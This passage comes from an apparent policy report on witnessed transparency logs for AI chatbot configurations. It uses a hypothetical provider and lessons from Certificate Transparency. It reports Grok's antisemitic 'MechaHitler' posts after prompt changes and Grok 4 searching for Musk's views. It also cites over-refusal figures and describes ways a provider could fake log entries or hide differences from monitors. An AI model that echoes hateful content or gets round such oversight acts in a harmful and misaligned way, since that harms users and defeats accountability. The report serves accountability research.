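Hashes and signatures practically settle whether the entry is in the log, and enough honest witnesses settle whether everyone sees the same log. The other two premises are ordinary factual claims about Lindholt's servers and the model. Suppose the journalist is certain of the log, 80% sure that entry 7 matches what Lindholt served and, if it does, 60% sure that the threshold explains the new answers. She should then be 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% sure that all the premises hold, and more witness signatures won't raise that figure.

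A false entry can also point to the right explanation. If Lindholt logged 0.85 and set 0.95, a looser filter did cause the new answers, but it was looser than the log shows.

One experiment can support both weaker premises if someone saved answers from the chat app before and after June 16. A specialist runs the configurations in entries 6 and 7 on the same questions. If the first configuration reproduces the earlier answers and the second reproduces the later ones, the entries probably describe what Lindholt served, and the difference between them probably accounts for the change. If neither matches, both premises remain unresolved.

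The cause of a problem sometimes lies outside the configuration. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system where AI drafts visit notes and follow-up of abnormal test results begins to worsen. Investigators need the version and prompt templates in use at the time, but they also need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited, which no configuration log would record.

### What each kind of entry reveals

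How much a reader learns depends on what the provider put in the entry.

| The log shows | A reader can conclude | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| a new prompt hash without the text | the prompt changed, and when | whether it was a comma or a political instruction |
| the old and new prompt text | the exact edit, which a specialist can test | the size of the effect and often its direction |
| a new threshold for a private classifier | whether that classifier became stricter or looser | how many questions it affects, and which |
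| a new weights hash | the provider claims to serve a different file | how the two versions behave |
| no entry | the provider recorded no change | whether there was one |

A weights hash is the least informative of the hashes because it changes both when the model is retrained and when the same weights are saved in another file format. It becomes useful if outsiders can match it to something they can run, such as a published open model or a snapshot that the API still serves.

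How much a verifier can conclude from finding no entry depends on the reasons for thinking the log is complete. WhatsApp's phones refuse to connect to a server whose prompt has no logged signature, so the absence of an entry there is good evidence that Meta added no new prompt. If a provider merely promises to log everything, the strength of that evidence depends on how far the verifier can trust the promise.

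Entry 6 records the new system prompt only as a hash, so the journalist can't tell what the prompt asks for. According to the entry, the prompt changed at 14:00 UTC on June 9, while the snapshot, classifier, threshold, temperature, routing and tools stayed the same. If the entry is true, she can set those aside when she looks into a complaint that began that afternoon. The entry also records that the product team approved the edit without the safety team, and that nobody reran the evaluations.

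Now suppose Lindholt reveals the text, and the edit is one added line that limits answers to 80 words unless the user asks for more. Most readers would conclude that answers got shorter, but they couldn't tell from the line whether the warnings survived. To find out, a specialist would ask both configurations which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and count the answers that name the toxic gas. If the share fell from 92% to 71%, about 75 answers from each configuration would give her an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at a 1% risk of a false alarm.

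### A threshold without its scores

The refusal classifier's hash, 4fa1, is the same in entries 6 and 7, so the classifier gives each question the same score as before. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 can therefore only reduce the classifier's refusals, because it now lets through questions that score between the two. If entry 7 had also shown a new classifier, the reader couldn't tell whether its refusals would fall, because 0.85 on the new scale might be stricter than 0.70 on the old one.

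Whether the change was good or bad depends on which questions fall in that band. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 questions a day, of which 1,000 ask for harmful help. Here are two ways the scores could be distributed:

| Score | Harmless questions, case A | Harmful questions, case A | Harmless questions, case B | Harmful questions, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 96,000 | 50 | 98,800 | 50 |
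| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,900 | 20 | 50 | 700 |
| 0.85 or more | 100 | 930 | 150 | 250 |

In case A, Lindholt needlessly refuses 2,900 fewer requests a day and lets through 20 more harmful ones. In case B, it needlessly refuses 50 fewer and lets through 700 more harmful ones. The log entry is identical in both cases, even though the change in case A is a sensible repair of an overcautious filter and the change in case B removes most of the protection. The main model may refuse some of the 700 harmful requests, so that figure is an upper limit on the harm.

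Lindholt could clear up most of this in the test report that entry 7 links to, by stating how many real questions scored in the band and how many of a random sample human reviewers judged harmful. A sample of fifty would be enough, since the reviewers would expect to find at most one harmful question in case A and about 47 in case B.

Moving a threshold changes how readily a system refuses without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Prompt edits often have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) varied the system prompt while keeping users' questions fixed, and found larger and more consistent effects on how readily models refused than on how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Entry 6 may therefore have changed Lindholt's refusals too, even though the classifier and its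 threshold did not change.

### Grok in July 2025

Readers can easily misread a public record of changes, as a case from 2025 shows. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI edited Grok's published system prompt. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the new text included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

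Nearly everyone linked Grok's behaviour to the weekend's update. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported the next day that the update appeared to be the cause. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

Late on July 11, xAI gave a different explanation in a statement on Grok's X account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and Willison (2025) both reproduce its central passage. According to xAI, an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8, which fits NPR's report that Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's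 *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes xAI as saying that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

xAI therefore did blame code upstream of the model, but it said the code caused the trouble by changing Grok's instructions. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what difference each made, and identified three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. The sentence about politically incorrect claims that people had read in the public prompt isn't among the three.

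If xAI is right, readers correctly suspected the instructions but blamed the wrong change. They assumed the published prompt contained all of Grok's instructions and inferred the cause from the timing.

xAI's own explanation is hard to check. The quoted passage gives no results from the experiments, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which sits badly with the idea that Grok was only echoing users. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* still attributes the outburst to the "politically incorrect" instruction. It adds that xAI withdrew that instruction for a time and restored it on July 15. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, blames an unauthorised change to the system prompt, although xAI described an update that went wrong, not an unauthorised one.

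Whether a log would have helped depends on what it hashed. A log of the prompt file in xAI's public repository would have shown an entry for the weekend and none for the night of July 7, which would have made the popular explanation look even stronger. If the servers had instead logged the complete instructions they passed to the model, the old lines would have appeared at 11 p.m., before most of the offensive posts. Outsiders could then have tested the weekend's sentence and xAI's three lines in all 16 combinations, on both neutral and hateful threads.

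xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and soon had another problem to explain. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said on the topic. xAI didn't mention any instruction to do so. It added lines to the published prompt to stop the behaviour and, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), said it was also working on a fix to the model itself. A log would have recorded the new lines, but the behaviour came before them. A logged prompt change can be an attempt to fix an existing behaviour, so a verifier who assumes that every change introduces a new one will get the order backwards in cases like this.

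### How much a small edit changes

The 25-word limit in Claude Code's prompt caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Three months later, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, and its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Both figures come from Anthropic and mainly concern coding, so the shorter prompt may have had other effects. Still, the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

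*OffTopicEval* (2025) divided a system prompt into eight paragraphs, added them one at a time and measured how often models refused questions outside their assigned job. On a harder set of such questions, the refusal rate of Qwen-3 30B rose from 2.50% to 23.52%. Accuracy on the questions the models were supposed to answer barely changed, so a provider that checked only ordinary performance would have missed the change in refusals. Mistral 24B already refused 88.90% of the plainly off-topic questions and improved little with the longer prompt.

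The same system prompt can have quite different effects on different model weights. *RefusalBench* (2026) put legitimate biology research questions to many models under one neutral system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 34.0%, and Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.4%. An instruction such as "When in doubt, refuse", from one of the paper's alternative prompts, could therefore raise Nova Pro's refusal rate much more than Opus's. To judge a logged prompt, a specialist needs the model snapshot named in the same entry.

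Overlapping changes are harder to judge. The three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 each affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic says that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Two unrelated experiments made one fault harder to reproduce. A log would have given outsiders the schedule, but to separate the effects they would have had to test all eight combinations of the three changes, or at least remove each change in turn.

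### Long prompts and lay readers

One objection to publishing prompts is that few people can read them sensibly. *Οδηγίες συστήματος*, a Greek news report from in.gr that quotes the Washington Post, describes prompts of 2,300 to 27,000 words that an Icelandic hobbyist extracted from popular chatbots. At 250 words a minute, the longest would take nearly two hours to read. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) cites a Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul on the same subject.

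Even a careful reading of a prompt can also mislead. One rule prohibited OpenAI's Codex from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to in.gr, OpenAI apparently added it because users had noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins, but the rule looks absurd or sinister to a newcomer. A prohibition may exist because the model has a bad habit, a lawyer was cautious or someone once complained, and the wording rarely shows which.

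Official prompts can also mislead readers about the full prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published with versions that outsiders had extracted from the same Claude models. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the official wording but only 8.9% of the extracted wording, which dealt mostly with tools. These figures are rough, because they can't verify that the extracted texts are complete or faithful, and their software sorted only 35 of 48 test passages correctly. But if the figures are even nearly right, someone who reads only the published prompts sees about 15% of the text and would overestimate how much of it is about safety.

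A log can show the difference between two versions, so when a release adds one line, readers see that line instead of several thousand words. This helps less when a release replaces thousands of words at once, as Patsakis and colleagues found some do. The logged hash should also cover the full text, including tools, so that an extract passed off as the whole prompt won't match it.

Lay readers don't have to predict the effect of an edit if specialists can measure it. New York Times reporters did this with Grok by applying system prompts that xAI had used at various times through Grok's API and asking 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say with the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the data suggested the left.

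FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Someone who had read only the prompts would hardly have expected the shift to the left.

The Times could run this test because xAI publishes its prompts and lets API customers set their own. But it tested the published text, so if the deprecated instructions of July 7 weren't in that text, the test could not have reproduced their effects.

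### The access a rerun needs

To compare entries 6 and 7 properly, a specialist would need more from Lindholt than an ordinary account:

- the old and the new snapshot, available by name for as long as people may dispute the change
- a way to use the logged system prompt as it stands, with no hidden text in front of it
- the same tools and routing as the chat app, and a saved copy of its document index
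- the classifier's scores, or a test service that lets her set the threshold
- permission to run the tests and publish the results, which many providers' terms may not give

The verifier also needs to send enough requests to detect a change. A sweep like the one in *RefusalBench*, cut down to one model and two prompts, would take 12 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 360 trials. That would be enough to detect a jump like Qwen-3's, which should take about 55 answers from each version. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% correct would take about 5,600 answers from each.

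If the prompt or the classifier has to stay secret, Lindholt could host both configurations and answer her questions without showing her the contents. But it could then hide any difference by running the same configuration twice. Attestation of the two servers would prevent this. Without attestation, she should compare the results with answers that she or others saved from the live app, because Lindholt can no longer change those.

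The verifier still has to decide whether the difference she measured matters. Chan notes that even accurate figures, such as 95% against 98% adherence to a company's stated rules, may not mean much. A fall in warnings about toxic gas from 92% to 71% is easier to judge because the verifier chose the question with a particular harm in mind.

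## Who should run, witness and watch the log

Finding people to read the log is separate from, and harder than, finding people to run it. The journalist looked up entry 7 because she had heard a rumour. Without that rumour, outsiders might never have read the entry, even in a valid log with six witness signatures on its checkpoint.

### Three jobs

| Job | What others rely on it for | How a failure comes to light |
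|---|---|---|
| Operator | accepting entries on time and keeping them available | everyone sees an outage, and witnesses refuse a rewritten history |
| Witness | refusing to sign a second history | two conflicting checkpoints carry its signature |
| Monitor | reading the entries and raising the alarm | often it doesn't, because a monitor that has stopped reading is as quiet as one with nothing to report |

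Once a log has witnesses, the operator needs the least trust. If enough witnesses are honest and keep copies of the entries, the operator can still be slow, go offline or refuse an entry, but not secretly. Witnesses need independence more than expertise, since they see only hashes.

Monitors need much more than witnesses do. transparency.dev points out that the same witness can serve almost any log, whereas a monitor has to suit a particular field. Lindholt's monitor must understand what a refusal threshold does, have access to the entries and have a reason to keep reading them.

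Witnesses also can't replace checks that the log keeps its promises. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) used protocol-analysis software to test whether Certificate Transparency can always identify who caused a fraudulent certificate to be accepted, without blaming anyone innocent. The basic system can do this only if the log is honest. Adding gossip about checkpoints didn't remove that condition, but auditing the log's promises did. Chrome audits a sample of them. Receipts are Lindholt's nearest equivalent to these promises, so someone would have to collect them from customers and check that the log contains the entries they name.

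### How browsers vet and retire certificate logs

*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists eight log operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. DigiCert, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia are also certificate authorities. According to *These Three Companies Are Doing the Internet a Solid* (2018), on Andrew Ayer's blog agwa.name, authorities had a reason to run logs because Chrome was about to reject unlogged certificates and they needed somewhere to log theirs. DigiCert and Sectigo (then called Comodo CA) also opened logs to their competitors' certificates.

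Money isn't the main obstacle any more. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda puts the cost of Geomys' log at $10,000 a year and thinks one person working business hours could meet the availability target. Lindholt's log would hold a tiny fraction as much data. Valsorda still calls the list of independent operators uncomfortably short.

A new operator must declare that it is independent of existing operators and tell Google if that changes. Google then tests the log, and testing and rollout together take about 100 days. After that, Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. Google reserves the right to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

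The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, because Google also runs logs. In 2016, after two of Google's logs had accepted certificates with invalid signatures, a participant on Chrome's policy list asked whether Chrome would remove those logs. In the thread, *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*, Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team compared the fault to earlier ones at Symantec, DigiCert and Venafi and leaned against removal. He may have been treating Google's logs the same way as the others.

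Ayer lists 23 log failures and classes 16 as fatal. He blames most of them on how the logs stored or merged entries, two on cosmic rays and one on a security breach. He couldn't establish the cause of four, and deliberate rewriting isn't among the causes he lists. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), also on agwa.name, he describes how DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed. His own monitor, Cert Spotter, computed a root from the first 65,569,149 entries that didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. One bit in the hash of one entry had flipped before the signing. DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have needed either a certificate that matched the wrong hash or a second checkpoint for the same size.

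Such failures hardly affect websites because each certificate carries promises from at least two logs. When Chrome retired Yeti 2025 after unrecoverable errors, Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, told site owners with promises embedded in their certificates that they didn't need to do anything. Existing certificates would still work as long as one of their other promises came from a log in good standing.

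Lindholt should likewise record its changes in two logs with different operators. It also needs a rule for replacing a broken log, because a provider that wanted to remove an embarrassing entry could blame a hardware fault and start a new log. The new log should begin with the last witnessed checkpoint and a copy of every entry from the old one.

DigiCert's failures in March 2025 show how an operator can receive repeated warnings and still miss a problem. Three of its logs fell days behind in adding entries they had promised to include. Google warned the company on March 17, but the engineers who first investigated reported no major problem. Further alerts about one log, Nessie 2025, arrived between March 20 and 30, but nobody acted on them until March 31, when entries were already missing. The company blamed "alert fatigue, gaps in knowledge/training, and lack of clear ownership" in an analysis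 that Blevins (2025) shared with Chrome's policy list in *DigiCert working to address log issues*.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its own systems. Fina revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one stayed valid for more than three months. The certificates were in public logs the whole time. People discovered them through a public discussion that began with a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025.

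Cloudflare was better placed than anyone to notice the unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1. It controls the address, operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about such certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits to three failures. The monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare hadn't built good enough filters for its huge number of legitimate certificates. The alerts were also so noisy that it hadn't switched them on for all its domains. Outsiders reported the certificates through its vulnerability programme on September 2 and 3, but staff misjudged both reports. They acted after a third report, on a public mailing list.

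Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices don't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up addresses don't require certificates to be logged and Fina could have skipped that step.

Specialist monitors also miss certificates. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that in earlier experiments with 6,000 domains, no monitor always returned every relevant certificate, and between 12.6% and 52.3% were missing from the results. They compared six monitors with one another for 52 days and found 14 likely faults. One service was case-sensitive, so a search for www.facebook.com would have missed a fraudulent certificate for WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm.

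Some of the most useful monitoring depends on a few committed people. Ayer, whose monitor caught the bit flip, also noticed in January 2026 that Valsorda had taken an old log offline while Chrome still listed it as usable, according to the thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*.

### Cloudflare for WhatsApp, and Microsoft for itself

Cloudflare does a witness's job, and some of an auditor's, for WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys, while each user's phone monitors its own key. Cloudflare also keeps the log for Private Processing, but nobody outside Meta can monitor the prompts, because Meta withholds their text.

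Meunier and Galicer offer Cloudflare's auditing to other companies, including for software releases. An AI provider could therefore probably hire a competent witness today, but it would still have to find its own monitors.

Microsoft took a different approach with Signing Transparency, a ledger of signed claims about the software that runs in its Azure cloud. The ledger runs on three machines whose AMD processors can attest to the software they have loaded, and any upgrade to the ledger's code must have an entry in the ledger before it can run. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) describes a review of about seven weeks that found four issues. Only one affected security, a typo that kept the code from fully checking attestation reports, and Microsoft fixed it.

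IOActive didn't examine the hardware or the initial setup, when staff load the first secrets, users and code. It warns that someone who compromised the service during setup could later make malicious changes that looked legitimate in the ledger. Outside witnesses would give Lindholt similar protection against a rewritten history without relying on one chip maker. But attested hardware can also enforce rules about what enters the log, such as rejecting any entry without an approval. An ordinary witness can't enforce that rule because it never sees the approvals.

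### Six candidates for an AI log

The provider can run the log itself if outsiders witness it and others hold the confidential entries. The table rates six candidates for these jobs.

| Candidate | Independence from the provider | Competence | Exposure to legal pressure | Confidential entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | none | knows its own system best | its home government can order it to omit an entry | already has them |
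| Infrastructure supplier | limited, since the provider may be a large customer | excellent at running logs, weaker at judging prompts | often under the same government as the provider | could store them encrypted |
| Rival providers | strong, possibly hostile | excellent | often the same regulators, plus competition law | should never see them |
| Non-profit | depends on its donors | good at running logs | few lawyers to resist an order | a leak or lawsuit could ruin it |
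| Government institute | strong | depends on its staff | takes orders from the state | has secrecy laws and cleared staff |
| Licensed auditor | limited if the provider pays | good at procedures, variable on AI | could lose its licence | used to keeping clients' secrets |

The best reasons to let the provider, Lindholt, run its own log are that its deployment software can detect exactly when a change happens and that an outside operator's outage could block a safety fix. The main objection is that Lindholt would control the log outsiders use to check it, but witnesses and independent copies answer most of this. Lindholt is still not a suitable judge of its own entries, except for detecting changes its staff didn't authorise.

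**An infrastructure supplier** like Cloudflare already does similar work at scale and has staff on call at all hours. But Lindholt could pressure it by threatening to take its business elsewhere. If the supplier also hosts Lindholt's servers, one outage could stop both the chatbot and the witness.

**Rival providers.** Other AI companies have the skill and the motive to catch Lindholt cheating, and as witnesses they would see only hashes. But they might use the position to obstruct a competitor. If each checkpoint needs signatures from six of eight witnesses, three rivals could stop every release by refusing to sign, so rivals should hold at most two of the eight places. Companies with similar secrets might also be lenient with one another, which is a reason not to rely on them as the only monitors.

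A non-profit funded by AI companies could be a good operator or witness, but it would find it harder to accuse its sponsors publicly. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has run certificate logs since 2019. It has no paying customers to protect, but Sectigo, a competing certificate authority, and Amazon's cloud business covered a significant part of the first log's cost (Let's Encrypt, 2019).

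**A government institute** could hold escrowed entries under secrecy laws and might have the power to demand an explanation. However, the same government might issue the secret orders that keep an entry out of the log, and foreign users would have no reason to trust the institute. Institutes from several countries could serve as witnesses. Four colluding witnesses are enough for a split view under the six-out-of-eight rule, so no country should control more than three.

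**Licensed auditors** are the best candidates for reading confidential entries, because they already work under professional secrecy and can lose their licences. The main objection is that their clients usually choose the audit's scope. Microsoft commissioned IOActive's review, and both companies approved its publication. Certificate authorities undergo yearly audits, yet browsers still require public logs. If a regulator or an industry fund chose and paid the auditor, Lindholt couldn't replace a critical one with a more lenient firm.

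### Who would read the log, and who would pay

A website owner watches for certificates issued in its name because a false one could harm its users. It can hire a company to do this. In *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, Dahlberg and Pulls (2017) explain that such services arose because a monitor has to run continuously and keep copies of the logs. Ayer's company SSLMate, for example, maintains a 51 TB database of every certificate log, mainly to power its alert service and search tool, according to agwa.name. Dahlberg and Pulls worried about trusting these services and proposed a way for customers to verify that the alerts they receive are complete.

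Monitors of an AI log could easily find changes but would struggle to decide whether they matter. Certificate monitors have almost the opposite difficulty, because certificate logs received about 15 million new records a day in 2022. Finding the relevant record is hard, but an owner can then compare it with the certificates it ordered. Lindholt's twenty changes a day amount to 7 MB a year, which a customer can download to check that an alert service missed nothing.

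If nine providers each logged twenty changes a day, and a reader spent five minutes on each change, the reading would take 15 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs. At $150,000 a job, that would cost $450,000 a year, excluding any testing, which is 45 times what Geomys spends on its certificate log. Software could first discard entries that change only minor settings. But an employee hiding an edit would try to make it look minor, so people should also read a random sample of the discarded entries.

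Some readers, such as a bank with a contracted configuration or Lindholt's security team, would have their own stake in the log. For the general chat app, specialists could each watch one subject. A poison information centre could keep fifty questions about household chemicals and rerun them whenever Lindholt logs a new prompt, threshold or snapshot. The centre can recognise a good answer, and it has a reason to check because people who follow bad ones may end up calling it. Suicide prevention groups or election authorities could do something similar.

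Subjects without an obvious specialist need paid readers. Rewards for each confirmed omission would attract people who enjoy looking for them, but someone who finds nothing for a year would earn nothing and probably stop. A fund that all providers pay into could hire regular monitors, as long as no provider chose its own. The contracts should name the person who responds to each alert and set a deadline, since DigiCert's alarms went unanswered partly because nobody was clearly responsible for them.

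Monitors also need signals for when to look closely, such as an empty approval field, a missed opening date, a burst of user complaints or an unexplained result from an outside test. The fund could test whether they respond by arranging for Lindholt to log a harmless change to a little-used product without the required approval, then seeing who asks about it. If nobody does within a week, the fund should hire different monitors.

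## What could make AI providers keep a log

Real AI providers would need a reason to do what Lindholt does, as certificate authorities did. Nothing formally obliges certificate authorities to log certificates, as Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency policies diverge with Apple's update* (2021) points out, but logging became effectively compulsory once Chrome required it, because Chrome has such a large share of the browser market.

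### How browsers made certificate authorities comply

Chrome started with a mild penalty. In September 2013 it announced a logging rule for extended validation certificates, an expensive type that made the browser show the company's legal name beside the web address. From January 2015, Chrome stopped showing the name if a site's certificate broke the rule, but it still loaded the site. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, reports that most authorities began putting log timestamps in these certificates only in the month before the deadline, and some never did. Verizon's authority issued 8,556 such certificates by July 2018, and 8,550 of them had no embedded timestamp.

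The next penalty was much harsher. In June 2016 Chrome began rejecting new Symantec certificates that weren't logged, because Symantec had issued certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. That October Chrome announced a plan to extend the rule to every certificate authority, and *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) changed the date to better support other browsers. The final rule covered certificates issued after April 30, 2018. According to *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* (O'Brien, 2018), visitors to a site that broke the rule would see a full-page warning from about July 24. By early September the rule applied to 42.6% of Chrome's encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied.

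Apple set its own cut-off at October 15, 2018, according to slides by Spann and Basile (2018). DigiCert's *Apple Announces Certificate Transparency Requirement* (2018) notes that the rule applied to all of macOS and iOS, not only to the browser, so an app could lose its connection too.

Chrome verified the timestamps automatically, in a median of 1.1 milliseconds and without contacting a log. If an authority refused to log, Chrome rejected its certificates, and visitors to the websites using them saw a warning. The owners of those sites then had good reason to complain to the authority that sold them the certificate. Chromium's developer documentation tells owners to do that, and to consider another authority if theirs doesn't support logging.

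Mistakes soon had consequences for certificate authorities. On April 21, 2021, Apple began requiring three timestamps instead of two for certificates that lasted more than about six months. Two days later GlobalSign, a certificate authority, learned that it had issued some of these certificates with only two and that connections were failing (GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021)).

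Some adoption was voluntary. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served, although no browser required this for most of its customers' sites. Stark and colleagues found that in January 2018, Cloudflare's certificates accounted for 42.4% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. A few large companies could do the work for all website owners.

Enforcement also caused problems for the browsers. In the week ending September 2, 2018, users clicked past 49.0% of Chrome's warnings about unlogged certificates, compared with 28.2% of all the certificate warnings they could bypass. In 19% of the 75 Chrome help forum discussions that Stark and colleagues read, users said that the site worked in another browser or that they would switch. The first company to enforce such a rule therefore risks losing users to companies that don't.

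### What a chatbot lacks

Lindholt writes the chat app that would have to refuse to connect to Lindholt's own servers. Google also runs logs and issues certificates, but Chrome's logging rule applied to hundreds of certificate authorities that had no control over Chrome. Only Lindholt can add a check to its app, and it can later remove it. Apple and WhatsApp did build such checks into their own software, so a provider can bind itself this way if it chooses to.

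Refusing unlogged configurations would also hurt the company that refuses them more than the AI provider. A website can replace a certificate in minutes because other authorities sell equivalent ones, but a company that has built a product on Lindholt's model would have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests before moving to a competitor. If its software rejected an unlogged configuration, its own customers would immediately lose the service, while Lindholt would lose only the fees for those requests.

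The API is more like the web than the chat app is, because the customer's own software receives the answers and can reject them.

| Source of pressure | Who can refuse | Can they check automatically? | What refusal costs the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software libraries and devices | the library's maintainers or the device maker | yes, if answers come with receipts or attestations | the business of every app that uses them |
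| Enterprise contracts | the customer | partly, by comparing log entries and receipts with the contract | fees and agreed penalties |
| Cloud marketplaces | the marketplace | yes, when a provider lists or updates a model | a sales channel |
| Government purchasing | the agency | no, staff review documents | a contract, and perhaps its reputation with other agencies |
| Insurance | the insurer | no, it reviews the risk at renewal | a higher premium or no cover |
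| Consumer-protection law | a regulator or court | no, it acts on complaints | fines or orders, often years later |
| Direct regulation | the regulator | partly, if the law requires a log that software can read | fines or exclusion from the market |

### Libraries and devices

Most programs reach a model through a library, a package of code that sends the request and reads the answer. An independent library could reject any answer that came without a receipt naming an entry in a witnessed log. Its maintainers could introduce this rule in stages, as Chrome did, perhaps starting with a warning that only developers see, then requiring receipts from any provider caught making unlogged changes, and finally requiring them for all new snapshots while old ones keep working.

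But no AI library has Chrome's power. Chrome had more than two billion installations when Stark and colleagues studied it. A developer who dislikes an AI library's rule can switch to Lindholt's own library in an afternoon, so several popular libraries and gateways would have to adopt the rule on the same date. Even then, Lindholt could get a receipt by logging a false configuration.

Attestation would be a better basis for refusal. Chan suggests that developers could use it to show that the system prompt in use matches the published one, but warns that it might slow the service down. He adds that a developer might accept a burdensome process only if it knows that others are trying to do the same, so he wants companies to announce their plans before carrying them out.

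A phone maker that built Lindholt's model into its operating system would have more leverage than a library. It would be a separate company from the provider, and it could refuse unlogged configurations for all its users at once, as Apple does with unlogged certificates. But it would probably negotiate in private, so Lindholt might end up logging only the configuration that serves those phones.

Such a check needs a rule for what to do when its list of trusted logs is out of date. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing the logging rule if their list is more than 70 days old. Apple's devices may behave differently. A developer reported in *CT Log List (assetVersion) Failing to Update on iOS 14/15* that some iPhones with an old list rejected working sites, including Bilibili and Douyin. For a chatbot, the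 Chrome approach seems better, because an old list would switch off a safeguard that few people had noticed, while continuing to enforce the rule would cut off customers of an honest provider.

### Enterprise contracts

A bank can write the log into its contract with Lindholt and have software compare each receipt with the configuration it agreed to. It can also set a penalty for unlogged changes. How large the penalty has to be depends on the chance of getting caught:

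```
penalty needed > gain from the hidden change / chance of detection
```

Suppose Lindholt could save $200,000 by secretly serving the bank a compressed model for a month. If the bank had a 10% chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter Lindholt. If a log and regular outside tests raised the chance to 50%, a penalty above $400,000 would be enough. The penalty could be smaller for a company that also cares about its reputation, but would have to be larger for one that expects to win the legal dispute.

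Some evidence suggests that paying customers get the transparency they need. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers offer dated or versioned model names through their APIs, and that five document how to fix a product to one version. Developers need fixed versions to test their software. Chatbot users can't look up which snapshot answers them, and they lack developers' bargaining power. Contracts could therefore lead providers to keep logs for large customers first, and to cover chat apps, where the silent updates to GPT-4o and Grok happened, last or not at all.

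Customers would also have to ask for the log before an incident. A bank's lawyers know how to demand audits and uptime guarantees, but they may never have heard of a configuration log. A small customer usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

### Marketplaces, governments and insurers

Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock could refuse to list models whose providers don't keep a log. They could check for a log automatically whenever a provider submitted a new version, and a delisted provider would lose many customers who buy all their computing from one company. But marketplaces compete for the most popular models, and the largest cloud companies have also invested in some of the providers they would have to police.

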